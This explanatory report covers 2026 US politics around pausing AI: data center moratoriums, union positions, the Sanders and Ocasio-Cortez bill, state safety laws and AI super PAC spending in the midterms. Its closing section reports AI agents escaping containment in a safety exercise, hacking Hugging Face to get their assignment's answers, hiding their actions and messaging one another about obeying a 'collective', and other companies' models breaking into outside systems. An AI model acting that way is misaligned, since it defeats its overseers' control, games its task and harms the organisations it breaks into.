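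Shapiro has since become much less welcoming to data centers. In August 2026 he signed an executive order with some of the strictest data center standards in the country, which the free-market R Street Institute criticized in *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem*. But the standards set terms for building data centers, and nothing in Shapiro's record suggests he wants AI companies to stop training better systems.

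### Unions on both sides

AI has brought construction unions a hiring boom. Data centers account for at least half the hours worked by one electricians' local around Washington, D.C., and at least 40 percent of those worked by building trades members in the Columbus, Ohio, area, according to union officials quoted in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026). A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

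Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built." American politicians, and some union officials, similarly argue that if the United States stopped building AI, China would still build it.

Other unions represent people AI might replace or monitor, but Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) shows that few were ready to oppose the builders. When Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called for a data center moratorium at an event in April, about half a dozen union leaders stood beside him. Only two, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, explicitly supported slowing down, and only the nurses' union had formally endorsed his bill. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, who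 also stood with Sanders, later said her union did not support a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO, the federation to which all these unions belong. In May the electrical workers' union asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban.

The AFL-CIO met in Minneapolis in June under a banner reading "AI should work for us." Its delegates told politicians they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, but not both. But their resolution asked for union labor on data center construction sites, for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for limits on AI in the workplace. Several leaders said they opposed a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

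No large union appears to have asked for a pause on AI development in these months. A pause on training new models would leave today's systems running, including those that nurses say hospital managers already use to watch them and cut staffing. It would do little for a union that wants control over how employers use AI. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, said in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance, and that Sanders's talk of human extinction had alienated some of them.

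A pause would threaten the building trades indirectly. It wouldn't close any construction sites, but companies that couldn't train larger systems would presumably order fewer data centers.

### Breaking the companies' power

The party's anti-monopoly wing thinks the main problem with AI is who owns it. Washington Examiner's *If populism is so great, why are blue states so unaffordable?* described a speech in which Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the wing's best-known member, accused abundance Democrats of "sucking up to the rich and powerful." In May 2026 she proposed taxing the energy that data centers use (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren for TIME* (2026)), and in June she argued for using antitrust law against technology companies that lock out competitors. She did not back a pause on advanced AI until September.

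Sanders offered the most radical version in June, when he announced plans for a public fund that would take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. The government would get voting shares and half the seats on each board, and dividends could help pay for Medicare and education. Trump said the same week that he would discuss federal stakes with the companies (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)).

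These goals partly conflict with a pause. Breaking up a large AI company creates more competitors that have a reason to hurry and need to be inspected. A pause also tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts. If AI profits helped pay for Medicare, a pause that reduced those profits would face a very large group of new opponents. But Sanders also wants the public's directors to be able to block decisions that harm citizens. If they had that power, a president who wanted a pause could try to get one through the companies' boards, without a new law.

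### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On December 16, 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had already been passing temporary bans since August, and in December more than 200 advocacy groups, led by Food and Water Watch, had written to congressional leaders to ask for a federal one. Most Democrats who were asked about Sanders's idea at the time rejected it.

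Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." Whether it would be one depends on the bill's text.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling AI chips need. Nobody could build or upgrade one until Congress passed laws to do all of the following:

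- have the federal government approve AI products as safe before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject them, deny them subsidies, and require union jobs.

Congress would also have to say expressly that the moratorium was over, so it would continue indefinitely if Congress did nothing.

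Companies could keep training better models with the chips they had, so the bill falls short of a pause. But it is much stricter than an ordinary halt to construction because it also bans upgrades, so companies could not easily replace old chips with new ones. The ban would probably start to limit them within a year or two.

The bill would also stop exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. This answers the objection that companies would build abroad instead. But since the required laws cover union jobs and shared wealth, hardly any country would qualify, and American chip makers would lose most of their foreign customers.

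The drafters quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Superintelligence Statement in the bill's findings, but the bill itself regulated data centers. By June, the emphasis on catastrophe had faded further. The March announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things unsafe AI products might threaten. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, with nine cosponsors, her office's announcement listed "long-term economic and social stability" instead (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). She still spoke of "existential harm" to society, but her examples were surveillance, deepfakes and electric bills.

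The same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, unexpectedly also backed a national moratorium. He would probably chair the committee if Democrats won the House, so his support mattered more than any cosponsor's. He cited air, water and power bills, and the four towns in his district that had already adopted moratoriums, but did not mention dangerous AI (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026)).

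McManus's union complained that Pallone had "blindsided allies and opponents alike" (UA, *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds*, 2026). By late July Pallone wanted to try federal rules first and keep a moratorium in reserve. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated." Chuck Schumer, his Senate counterpart, assured union leaders that Senate Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

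### State moratoriums in both parties

Proposals for data center moratoriums advanced faster in the states. In April, Maine's legislature became the first to approve a statewide moratorium, but unions withdrew their support for the bill and Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

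Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for reelection, had said that towns should decide. On July 14, instead of signing the bill, she issued a narrower executive order that suspends certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state agency finishes an environmental study.

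New York gave up fairly little by going first with Hochul's order. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. New York had only four data centers of the largest kind, although developers had applied to build 39 more (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*).

Republicans also called for pauses on data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators in August to freeze approvals of data center grid connections until the state finished an audit (Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026)). Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on data centers a few weeks before he called for slowing AI itself. Stacy Garrity, the Republican running against Shapiro in Pennsylvania, supported a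 "pause" on data centers. Among Democrats, Amy Acton, who was running for governor of Ohio, supported a "conditional moratorium," and the socialist legislator Francesca Hong advertised herself as the only candidate in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor who supported a one-year halt (Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*).

### Why construction was easier to oppose

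In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about a billion-dollar data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke against the project, and the comments went on until after two in the morning. Six months later, 200 people came to a protest in San Francisco that was the largest AI safety protest the country had seen. Understanding AI describes both events, and the difference in turnout shows most of what the demand to stop data centers has and the demand to pause AI lacks.

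Howell's residents knew where the building would go and could ask their township to reject it. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Local opponents stopped more than 25 projects around the country in 2025, according to the news site Heatmap, and each success gave the next town a reason to try. The protesters in San Francisco, however, wanted several companies to agree to stop together, which a planning commission cannot order.

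Neighbors can also oppose a data center for different reasons. Farmers may worry about wells, retirees about electricity bills and environmentalists about gas turbines. Press accounts cited water most often, although data centers use little of it compared with farms or factories. A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, as did more than 60 percent of Republicans. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. That is probably true of some opponents, but farmers who are worried about their wells do not necessarily support a pause.

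A state pause is also less politically risky than a national one. When residents of Matthews, North Carolina, drove off a data center, the developer proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north. A governor who pauses permits can likewise expect the country's AI industry to carry on elsewhere, so the objection about China hardly applies. For the same reason, a state pause does little for anyone who wants AI development to stop. A national moratorium would face the objection about China, which may be part of why Jeffries and Schumer kept their distance while state candidates did not.

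### The House Democrats' AI commission

Democrats in Congress spent June arguing about state AI laws. The leaders of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy quickly rejected a draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that included a three-year freeze on those laws.

Jeffries had set up the commission in December 2025 and put Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina in charge. Critics immediately objected to its links to industry. The Nation (2025) reported that Gottheimer owned more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. On January 8, eleven groups, including the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, wrote to Jeffries that the commission's leaders had deep ties to Big Tech. They wanted an AI policy that broke with Trump's before the midterms. Lieu said the commission was working toward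 a single federal standard and asked companies whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress, which to the critics sounded like preempting state laws.

But when Trahan proposed a federal standard that would suspend state laws, the commission said the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed the preemption.

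Lieu, who is also vice chair of the House Democrats, then qualified the rejection by telling reporters that the commission "only speaks for itself," not for the party's leaders or its other members. He promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. Like Trahan, he considered regulation urgent, but he said a bill needed real agreement behind it first. The draft lacked full Republican support too. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, planned to look to Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte for AI legislation.

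The commission's critics had predicted that it would side with the industry, but it opposed the industry on preemption. This is evidence against the simplest version of their charge, but only weak evidence of independence, because the commission's leaders risked little by rejecting a draft that organized labor already opposed. Both sides of the dispute assumed that AI development would continue. Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, was negotiating three years later over which level of government should regulate the companies.

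### What Axios asked

On August 10, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He reminded them of their past promises, including OpenAI's promise to halt development if its systems became dangerous enough, and argued that it was time to do so. "Pause AI development," he wrote. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." He said he and his colleagues would act if the companies refused (Sanders published the letter in full). He partly followed through on September 3, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

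Axios then put three questions to nearly 20 Democrats whom people in politics considered possible presidential candidates for 2028. It asked whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building such machines, whether they backed a moratorium on data centers, and whether they were concerned that regulation could make the United States lose the AI arms race. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reported that none of them embraced a halt to the technology, and only one directly answered the question about it. About half did not reply.

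| Possible candidate | On halting AI development | On data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Rahm Emanuel, former mayor of Chicago | "A pause is fine — but then what?" | Faster permits; big technology companies pay for grid upgrades |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Her chief of staff declined to comment | Leads the moratorium bill in the House |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | Did not address it directly; AI must follow the principles of the Pope's encyclical | A pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
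| Josh Shapiro | No position reported | His administration criticized "irresponsible" data centers |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | No position reported | Revoked their tax breaks |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | No position reported | None in communities that don't want them |
| Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker, senators from Maryland and New Jersey | No position reported | A bill to make them pay their own energy costs |
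| Chris Murphy, senator from Connecticut | No position reported; his office sent an essay calling talk of ethical AI "whitewash" | No position reported |
| Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg | No reply | No reply |

Sanders had asked about machines that humans cannot control, but even Emanuel's answer was mostly about energy. He said the real question was how to use the time a pause would buy to plan for "America's energy needs," which is a reply to someone who wants to stop data centers.

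Sanders's wording should have been easy to endorse, because no politician campaigns for AI that people can't control. A cautious candidate could have agreed with the sentence without committing to the policy. Hardly any of these Democrats criticized Sanders, either. Booker had flatly told a Senate hearing in 2023 that there would be no pause, but in 2026 his staff answered with a bill about electricity costs. A spokesperson's reply commits a politician to little, and an unanswered email to even less, so the reporter's inquiry is better evidence of what these Democrats were avoiding than of what they believed.

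### Five explanations for the silence

Progressives prefer to blame money for Democrats' silence on halting AI. Political consultants and advocates told Axios in January that some Democrats feared losing still more support from Silicon Valley, which had already moved right. The Nation repeated a report that Hochul had rewritten New York's AI safety bill using language favored by companies whose executives held fundraisers for her. But Hochul paused data centers seven months later. Wealthy donors may explain some of the silence, but they can't explain why Ocasio-Cortez, who raises most of her money from small donors, joined her better-connected rivals in declining to comment on halting AI.

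Some Democrats also feared looking hostile to technology. A House Democratic aide said condemning data centers risked making the party seem "as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are." Liccardo and Third Way made similar arguments in public. But a candidate who feared this would gain by disagreeing with Sanders, and only Emanuel came close to doing so.

Investments in their states gave Shapiro and Whitmer a reason to avoid the subject. Amazon, for example, had promised $20 billion for two sites in Pennsylvania. But that reason applies mainly to governors, and it did not stop Shapiro and Pritzker from turning against data centers once voters had.

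The evidence on union jobs is stronger, at least for construction. In Colorado, a Democratic state senator added tax breaks to her data center bill to win labor's support, but she didn't get it and withdrew the bill days before the session ended. Plautz (2026) reported in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that union opposition also helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. Schumer chose an audience of union leaders to say that his party was not against building. Union jobs better explain why national Democrats avoided a data center moratorium than why they were silent on AI development, which unions had hardly discussed.

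The remaining explanation, uncertainty about voters, fits the pattern best. On data centers, candidates could see polls showing 70 percent opposition and town halls full of their neighbors. Candidates in both parties who faced an election in November moved quickly, despite donors and unions. Nobody had comparable evidence that voters would reward a candidate for halting AI or punish one for refusing. With no primary until 2028, saying nothing was the safest choice, which explains why so few of them attacked Sanders and why none joined him.

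The progressive pollster Adam Carlson called this caution "a big strategic error" and worried that JD Vance might claim the issue by endorsing a data center moratorium before the leading Democrats did. Carlson guessed that the candidates were waiting for the results of the November 3 midterm elections.

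## Legislators who back restraint and the risks they ran, 2024 to 2026

The possible presidential candidates who avoided Axios's questions in August 2026 about halting AI could safely wait to take a position. By then a few state legislators had spent as long as two years on AI bills, and other politicians could see what had happened to those legislators. None of the bills would have paused AI, but the legislators' experiences are still among the best examples for a politician who is thinking about backing a pause.

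### What a lone sponsor risks

A movement without a party needs individual legislators who will draft and introduce its demand as a bill, argue for it in committee and reintroduce it if it fails. A lone sponsor has no party to share the political risk, and opponents know exactly whom to attack.

The most visible risk is hostile spending. The cryptocurrency industry showed how it works in 2024, when its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against a few critics and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Such threats also influence politicians the group never attacks. Wilkins argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (September 2026) that fear of the AI industry kept both parties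 from acting on voters' mistrust of it.

A sponsor can also lose donors, which hurts most in places like San Francisco, where many donors work in technology. Party leaders can weaken the bill, keep it from a vote or support someone else in the next primary. Sponsors also risk ridicule, which is harder to measure. Many voters find it strange to hear a legislator warn that software might kill everyone, and President Trump gave opponents an easy reply when he called the idea a hoax.

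### How Hochul narrowed the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly, has a degree in computer science and used to work for Palantir, a data analysis company. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

Under that version, developers of the largest models would have had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

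Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

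The amendments also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. This was the biggest loss for supporters of a pause, because no other provision could have kept a system off the market. Hochul said matching California would give companies a common standard, while her critics pointed to her fundraisers with technology executives. Bores had little leverage because Hochul could have vetoed the whole bill, so he accepted the weaker law and campaigned on it.

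### The primary in New York's 12th district

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and California's Scott Wiener announced campaigns for the U.S. House in the same week of October 2025. Bores wanted the Manhattan seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. A month later he became the first target of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg and Anna Brockman had funded. The network's leaders said state laws like his would help China win the AI race.

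Many of the attack ads had little to do with AI safety. Some criticized Bores for his years at Palantir, which makes software used by immigration agents. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also backed the network behind the ads, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

By March 2026 the AI super PACs had spent $2.55 million on the race. Each side gave reporters a poll showing that its own ads were working, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found the results so different that the ads' effect was unclear. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzed federal filings, put the two networks'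 total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

On June 23 Bores finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a legislator who wrote a state AI law, but its money probably did not decide the race. Bores's defenders had spent nearly twice as much as his attackers. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, which helps in Nadler's district. He also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject Bores's position by choosing him.

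The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin is an ally, and little-known candidates usually poll low at first, but the attacks did bring Bores national attention and a very large defense fund. Bores told The Intercept that the money had made AI a bigger issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

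Other legislators may still draw the simpler lesson that Bores sponsored an AI bill, faced $8 million in attacks and lost. Leading the Future began with about $100 million, enough for roughly 12 campaigns that size, so it can afford such attacks only while sponsors are few. If a party with more than 200 House members took the same position, the network could not punish them all.

### Scott Wiener's second bill

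Wiener had more success with a weaker bill. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, experts he had appointed recommended that the state focus on making companies disclose more. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did this and dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, as well as its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

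In November 2026 Wiener won California's 11th district, the seat Nancy Pelosi was leaving after decades. Public First's Democratic arm supported him. Leading the Future seems not to have opposed him, at least through the primary. Citation Needed's spending tracker, which accompanies the writer Molly White's newsletter, showed that the network had spent about $8 million against Democrats by the summer. Essentially all of that went to the campaign against Bores.

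The network may have thought Wiener too hard to beat. He had held office in San Francisco since 2011 and was best known for laws that made housing easier to build. His career also shows that a Democrat can support both the abundance movement's cause and AI safety rules. But two candidates in two cities are weak evidence of what the attacks did, because Bores might have lost anyway and Wiener might have won even if the network had attacked him.

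By the time Bores and Wiener faced voters, both had moved to laws that let developers keep building and releasing models as long as they told the government enough about them. Their governors, both Democrats, influenced those laws more than any super PAC did.

### A Republican bill in Utah

By the same summer tally, Leading the Future had spent nothing against any Republican. A Republican who sponsors an AI bill has more to fear from the White House than from the group.

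Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have protected whistleblowers and required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. Axios reported that in February the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The legislature ended its session in March without passing the bill.

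The bill was no stricter than the law Newsom had signed, and it came from a member of the president's party in one of the most Republican states. A few legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, so the White House didn't have to persuade Fiefia to drop it. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, had defended states' right to regulate AI, but the bill never reached him for signature.

### Where the money came from

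At the end of March 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles reports to the Federal Election Commission, showed that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, more than 99 percent of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The network said in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, which may explain part of the gap.

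Sledge also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept separate committees. In June, two of them held a combined $65 million and had spent none of it, which still gave anyone planning a state AI bill reason to worry.

The Public First network supports stronger AI rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party arms. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February and promised another $20 million in July (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation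 advocate super PAC* (2026)).

Two newer groups set out to punish candidates for their ties to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers, the American Federation of Teachers and a union of university professors. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

Using the Transformer tracker, Gage put spending by all AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. The total in White's tracker, which differs in what it counts, was $79 million. The next reports were due at the Federal Election Commission on December 3 and could change what is known about donors. They should change the spending totals less, because super PACs have to report large purchases within a day or two. By December 1, for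 example, Transformer listed $2.51 million in spending by Building the Future, a late addition to the Leading the Future network, all for one Senate candidate.

These sums are modest for American elections. Outside groups spent a total of $3.69 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so AI groups accounted for about 2 percent. Their money could dominate a single primary, as it did in Manhattan, but not a national election.

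### The November results

Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests after the primaries. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the group, which some had called a "death star" for critics of AI, as fading. Stan reported that the group finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

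The table lists the main general election results for candidates the groups supported or opposed, but leaves out most safe seats. Some of the money was spent during primaries.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Won: Jared Moskowitz, Florida | Lost: Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate; Aaron Flint, Montana; Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group (supported) | None | Lost: Senate candidates Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Roger Marshall |
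| Public First (supported) | Won: Scott Wiener, California; Manny Rutinel, Colorado; Brian Poindexter, Ohio; Bob Brooks, Pennsylvania | Won: Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, Texas; Rhett Marques, Alabama; Scott Singer, Florida |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | Lost: Jimmy Gomez, California | Lost: Jon Husted, Ohio Senate; Flint; Buckhout; Jay Feely, Arizona |
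| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Lost: Husted; Marshall; House members Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan |

The industry's worst result was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Estimates of what Leading the Future spent on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

Public First wanted allies in both parties, but four of the five best-known Republicans it backed lost. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that it spent $960,000 in Alabama to help Marques win his primary, but he then lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favor Republicans. Ricketts won, but Public First contributed little to his victory. It spent only $263,000 on his primary, while the crypto industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election. The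 network's Democrats did well, but a federal safety law will probably need Republican votes in the Senate, so its failure to elect more Republicans makes such a law harder to pass.

The populist groups counted defeats for all 11 of their targets, but Husted is on both lists, so they beat ten people, nine of them Republicans. Husted and Marshall were Josh Hawley's most likely Republican partners on a data center moratorium. Groups that treat AI as a reason to elect Democrats can therefore remove the few Republicans who might have supported a limit on AI.

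### Separating the money from the wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November, so almost any group that opposed Republicans looks effective. In Florida's 25th district, for example, the industry group Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, while most of the industry's other candidates in close races lost, and party is the obvious explanation.

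According to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, put 91 percent of its general election money behind winners. Its Republican counterpart, the Congressional Leadership Fund, put 4 percent behind winners. If each of the populists' nine Republican targets had a 91 percent chance of losing regardless of the ads, all nine would lose about 43 percent of the time. This baseline is rough because the 91 percent is a share of dollars, and because races in a wave tend to go the same way, which makes nine losses more likely.

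Win rates can also overstate a group's influence, because a group can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are likely to win anyway. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A better comparison would start from each candidate's expected result, given the district's past votes and the national swing. It would then compare the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom the groups ignored. If the targeted Republicans fell nine points short of their 2024 results and the others fell eight points short, the ads could have lowered the targeted candidates' results by at most about one point. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because groups choose targets who already look weak. Similar ads also ran in districts the groups ignored. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy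 group that wants tougher rules for technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic ads about holding the industry to account.

The most reliable way for a group to test whether its ads change votes is to show them to randomly chosen households or television markets and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. No AI group appears to have published such an experiment.

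A national swing between parties can't decide a primary, since all the candidates belong to one party, but primary results are hard to interpret for other reasons, as the argument over Bores shows. A swing against Republicans can hardly explain Gomez's defeat either, because his Los Angeles district is so Democratic. That makes his defeat more interesting than those of the nine Republicans, but one race can't show whether Guardrails Alliance or something else caused it.

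Even if the spending changed votes, AI might not have been the reason. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that ads from Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA," while an ad in Texas called Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Politicians who win this way may feel indebted to a donor, but they have no reason to think voters elected them to do anything about AI.

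### Who won on what

Most of the winning candidates whom AI groups celebrated had supported safety rules. Wiener had written SB 53, and Rutinel had sponsored Colorado's broad AI law as a state legislator. Neither law stops anyone from training a more capable system.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, went much further. He called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and Guardrails Alliance backed him. He called AI the most important issue of the election, though he tied it to jobs and the cost of living. His opponent, Mike Rogers, had called for a slowdown. Because both candidates favored some kind of restraint, the result can't show that voters preferred it to faster development.

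El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can call for a ban on superintelligence in a swing state and win, at least in a very good year for Democrats. But apart from sitting members of Congress, some of whom had backed a halt by September, none of the winners the AI groups supported appears to have run on pausing frontier AI. The election left the question that worried Democrats in August mostly unanswered because hardly any candidates had tested it.

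### Whether to take an AI company's money

Supporters of a pause disagree about whether Anthropic's money helps them. The Bores race is the strongest argument that it does. Without Public First, he would have faced $8 million in attacks with little more than his own campaign funds, and other legislators would have seen how cheaply the industry could remove a critic. Few other donors with comparable sums wanted AI rules. Anthropic was also paying to promote laws that would bind it, which gives its position some credibility.

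The Campaign Legal Center, which works to limit money in politics, sees the same problem in the spending on both sides. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and argues that a tiny group is buying influence over the rules for its own business. Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. The New York law weakens that charge because its revenue threshold exempts any company small enough to find compliance a burden.

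Anthropic says Public First Action may not spend the company's donations on elections. The restriction matters less than it might seem, because if those donations pay for the nonprofit's publicity and lobbying, it can spend other donors' money on campaigns. The nonprofit had received $30 million from donors it did not name.

The money also gives opponents an easy way to dismiss a warning. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, described Anthropic's allies as funding supposedly independent organizations that warn about AI. A legislator who repeats a scientist's argument has to spend time explaining the donors, even if the argument is sound.

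A pause creates a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic sells frontier AI, and Amodei has said that a pause would have to be global to work. A legislator who wants safety tests can agree with the company on nearly everything, but one who wants American laboratories to stop training larger systems would be asking a major supporter to give up its main business, and might hesitate. A candidate can guess what a donor wants without being told, though nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic or Public First has pressed a candidate to drop such a demand.

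Guardrails Alliance says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic." If it succeeds, candidates may have to turn down help from Public First as well as from Leading the Future. They might also hesitate to accept help from Guardrails, because some of its donors work in the AI industry.

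## September to December 2026: a ban bill and a Democratic victory

In August 2026, nearly every possible Democratic presidential candidate avoided the question of halting AI development. By mid-September, the party's leader in the House wanted to slow it down. By early December, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and some of their members wanted a pause to be first on the agenda.

### Runaway agents and a researcher's warning

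The alarm began in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published some of the agents' messages to one another, including "We should obey collective," and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

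Politicians who worried about losing control of AI could now describe an actual incident with a known victim, whereas before they mostly had to rely on forecasts.

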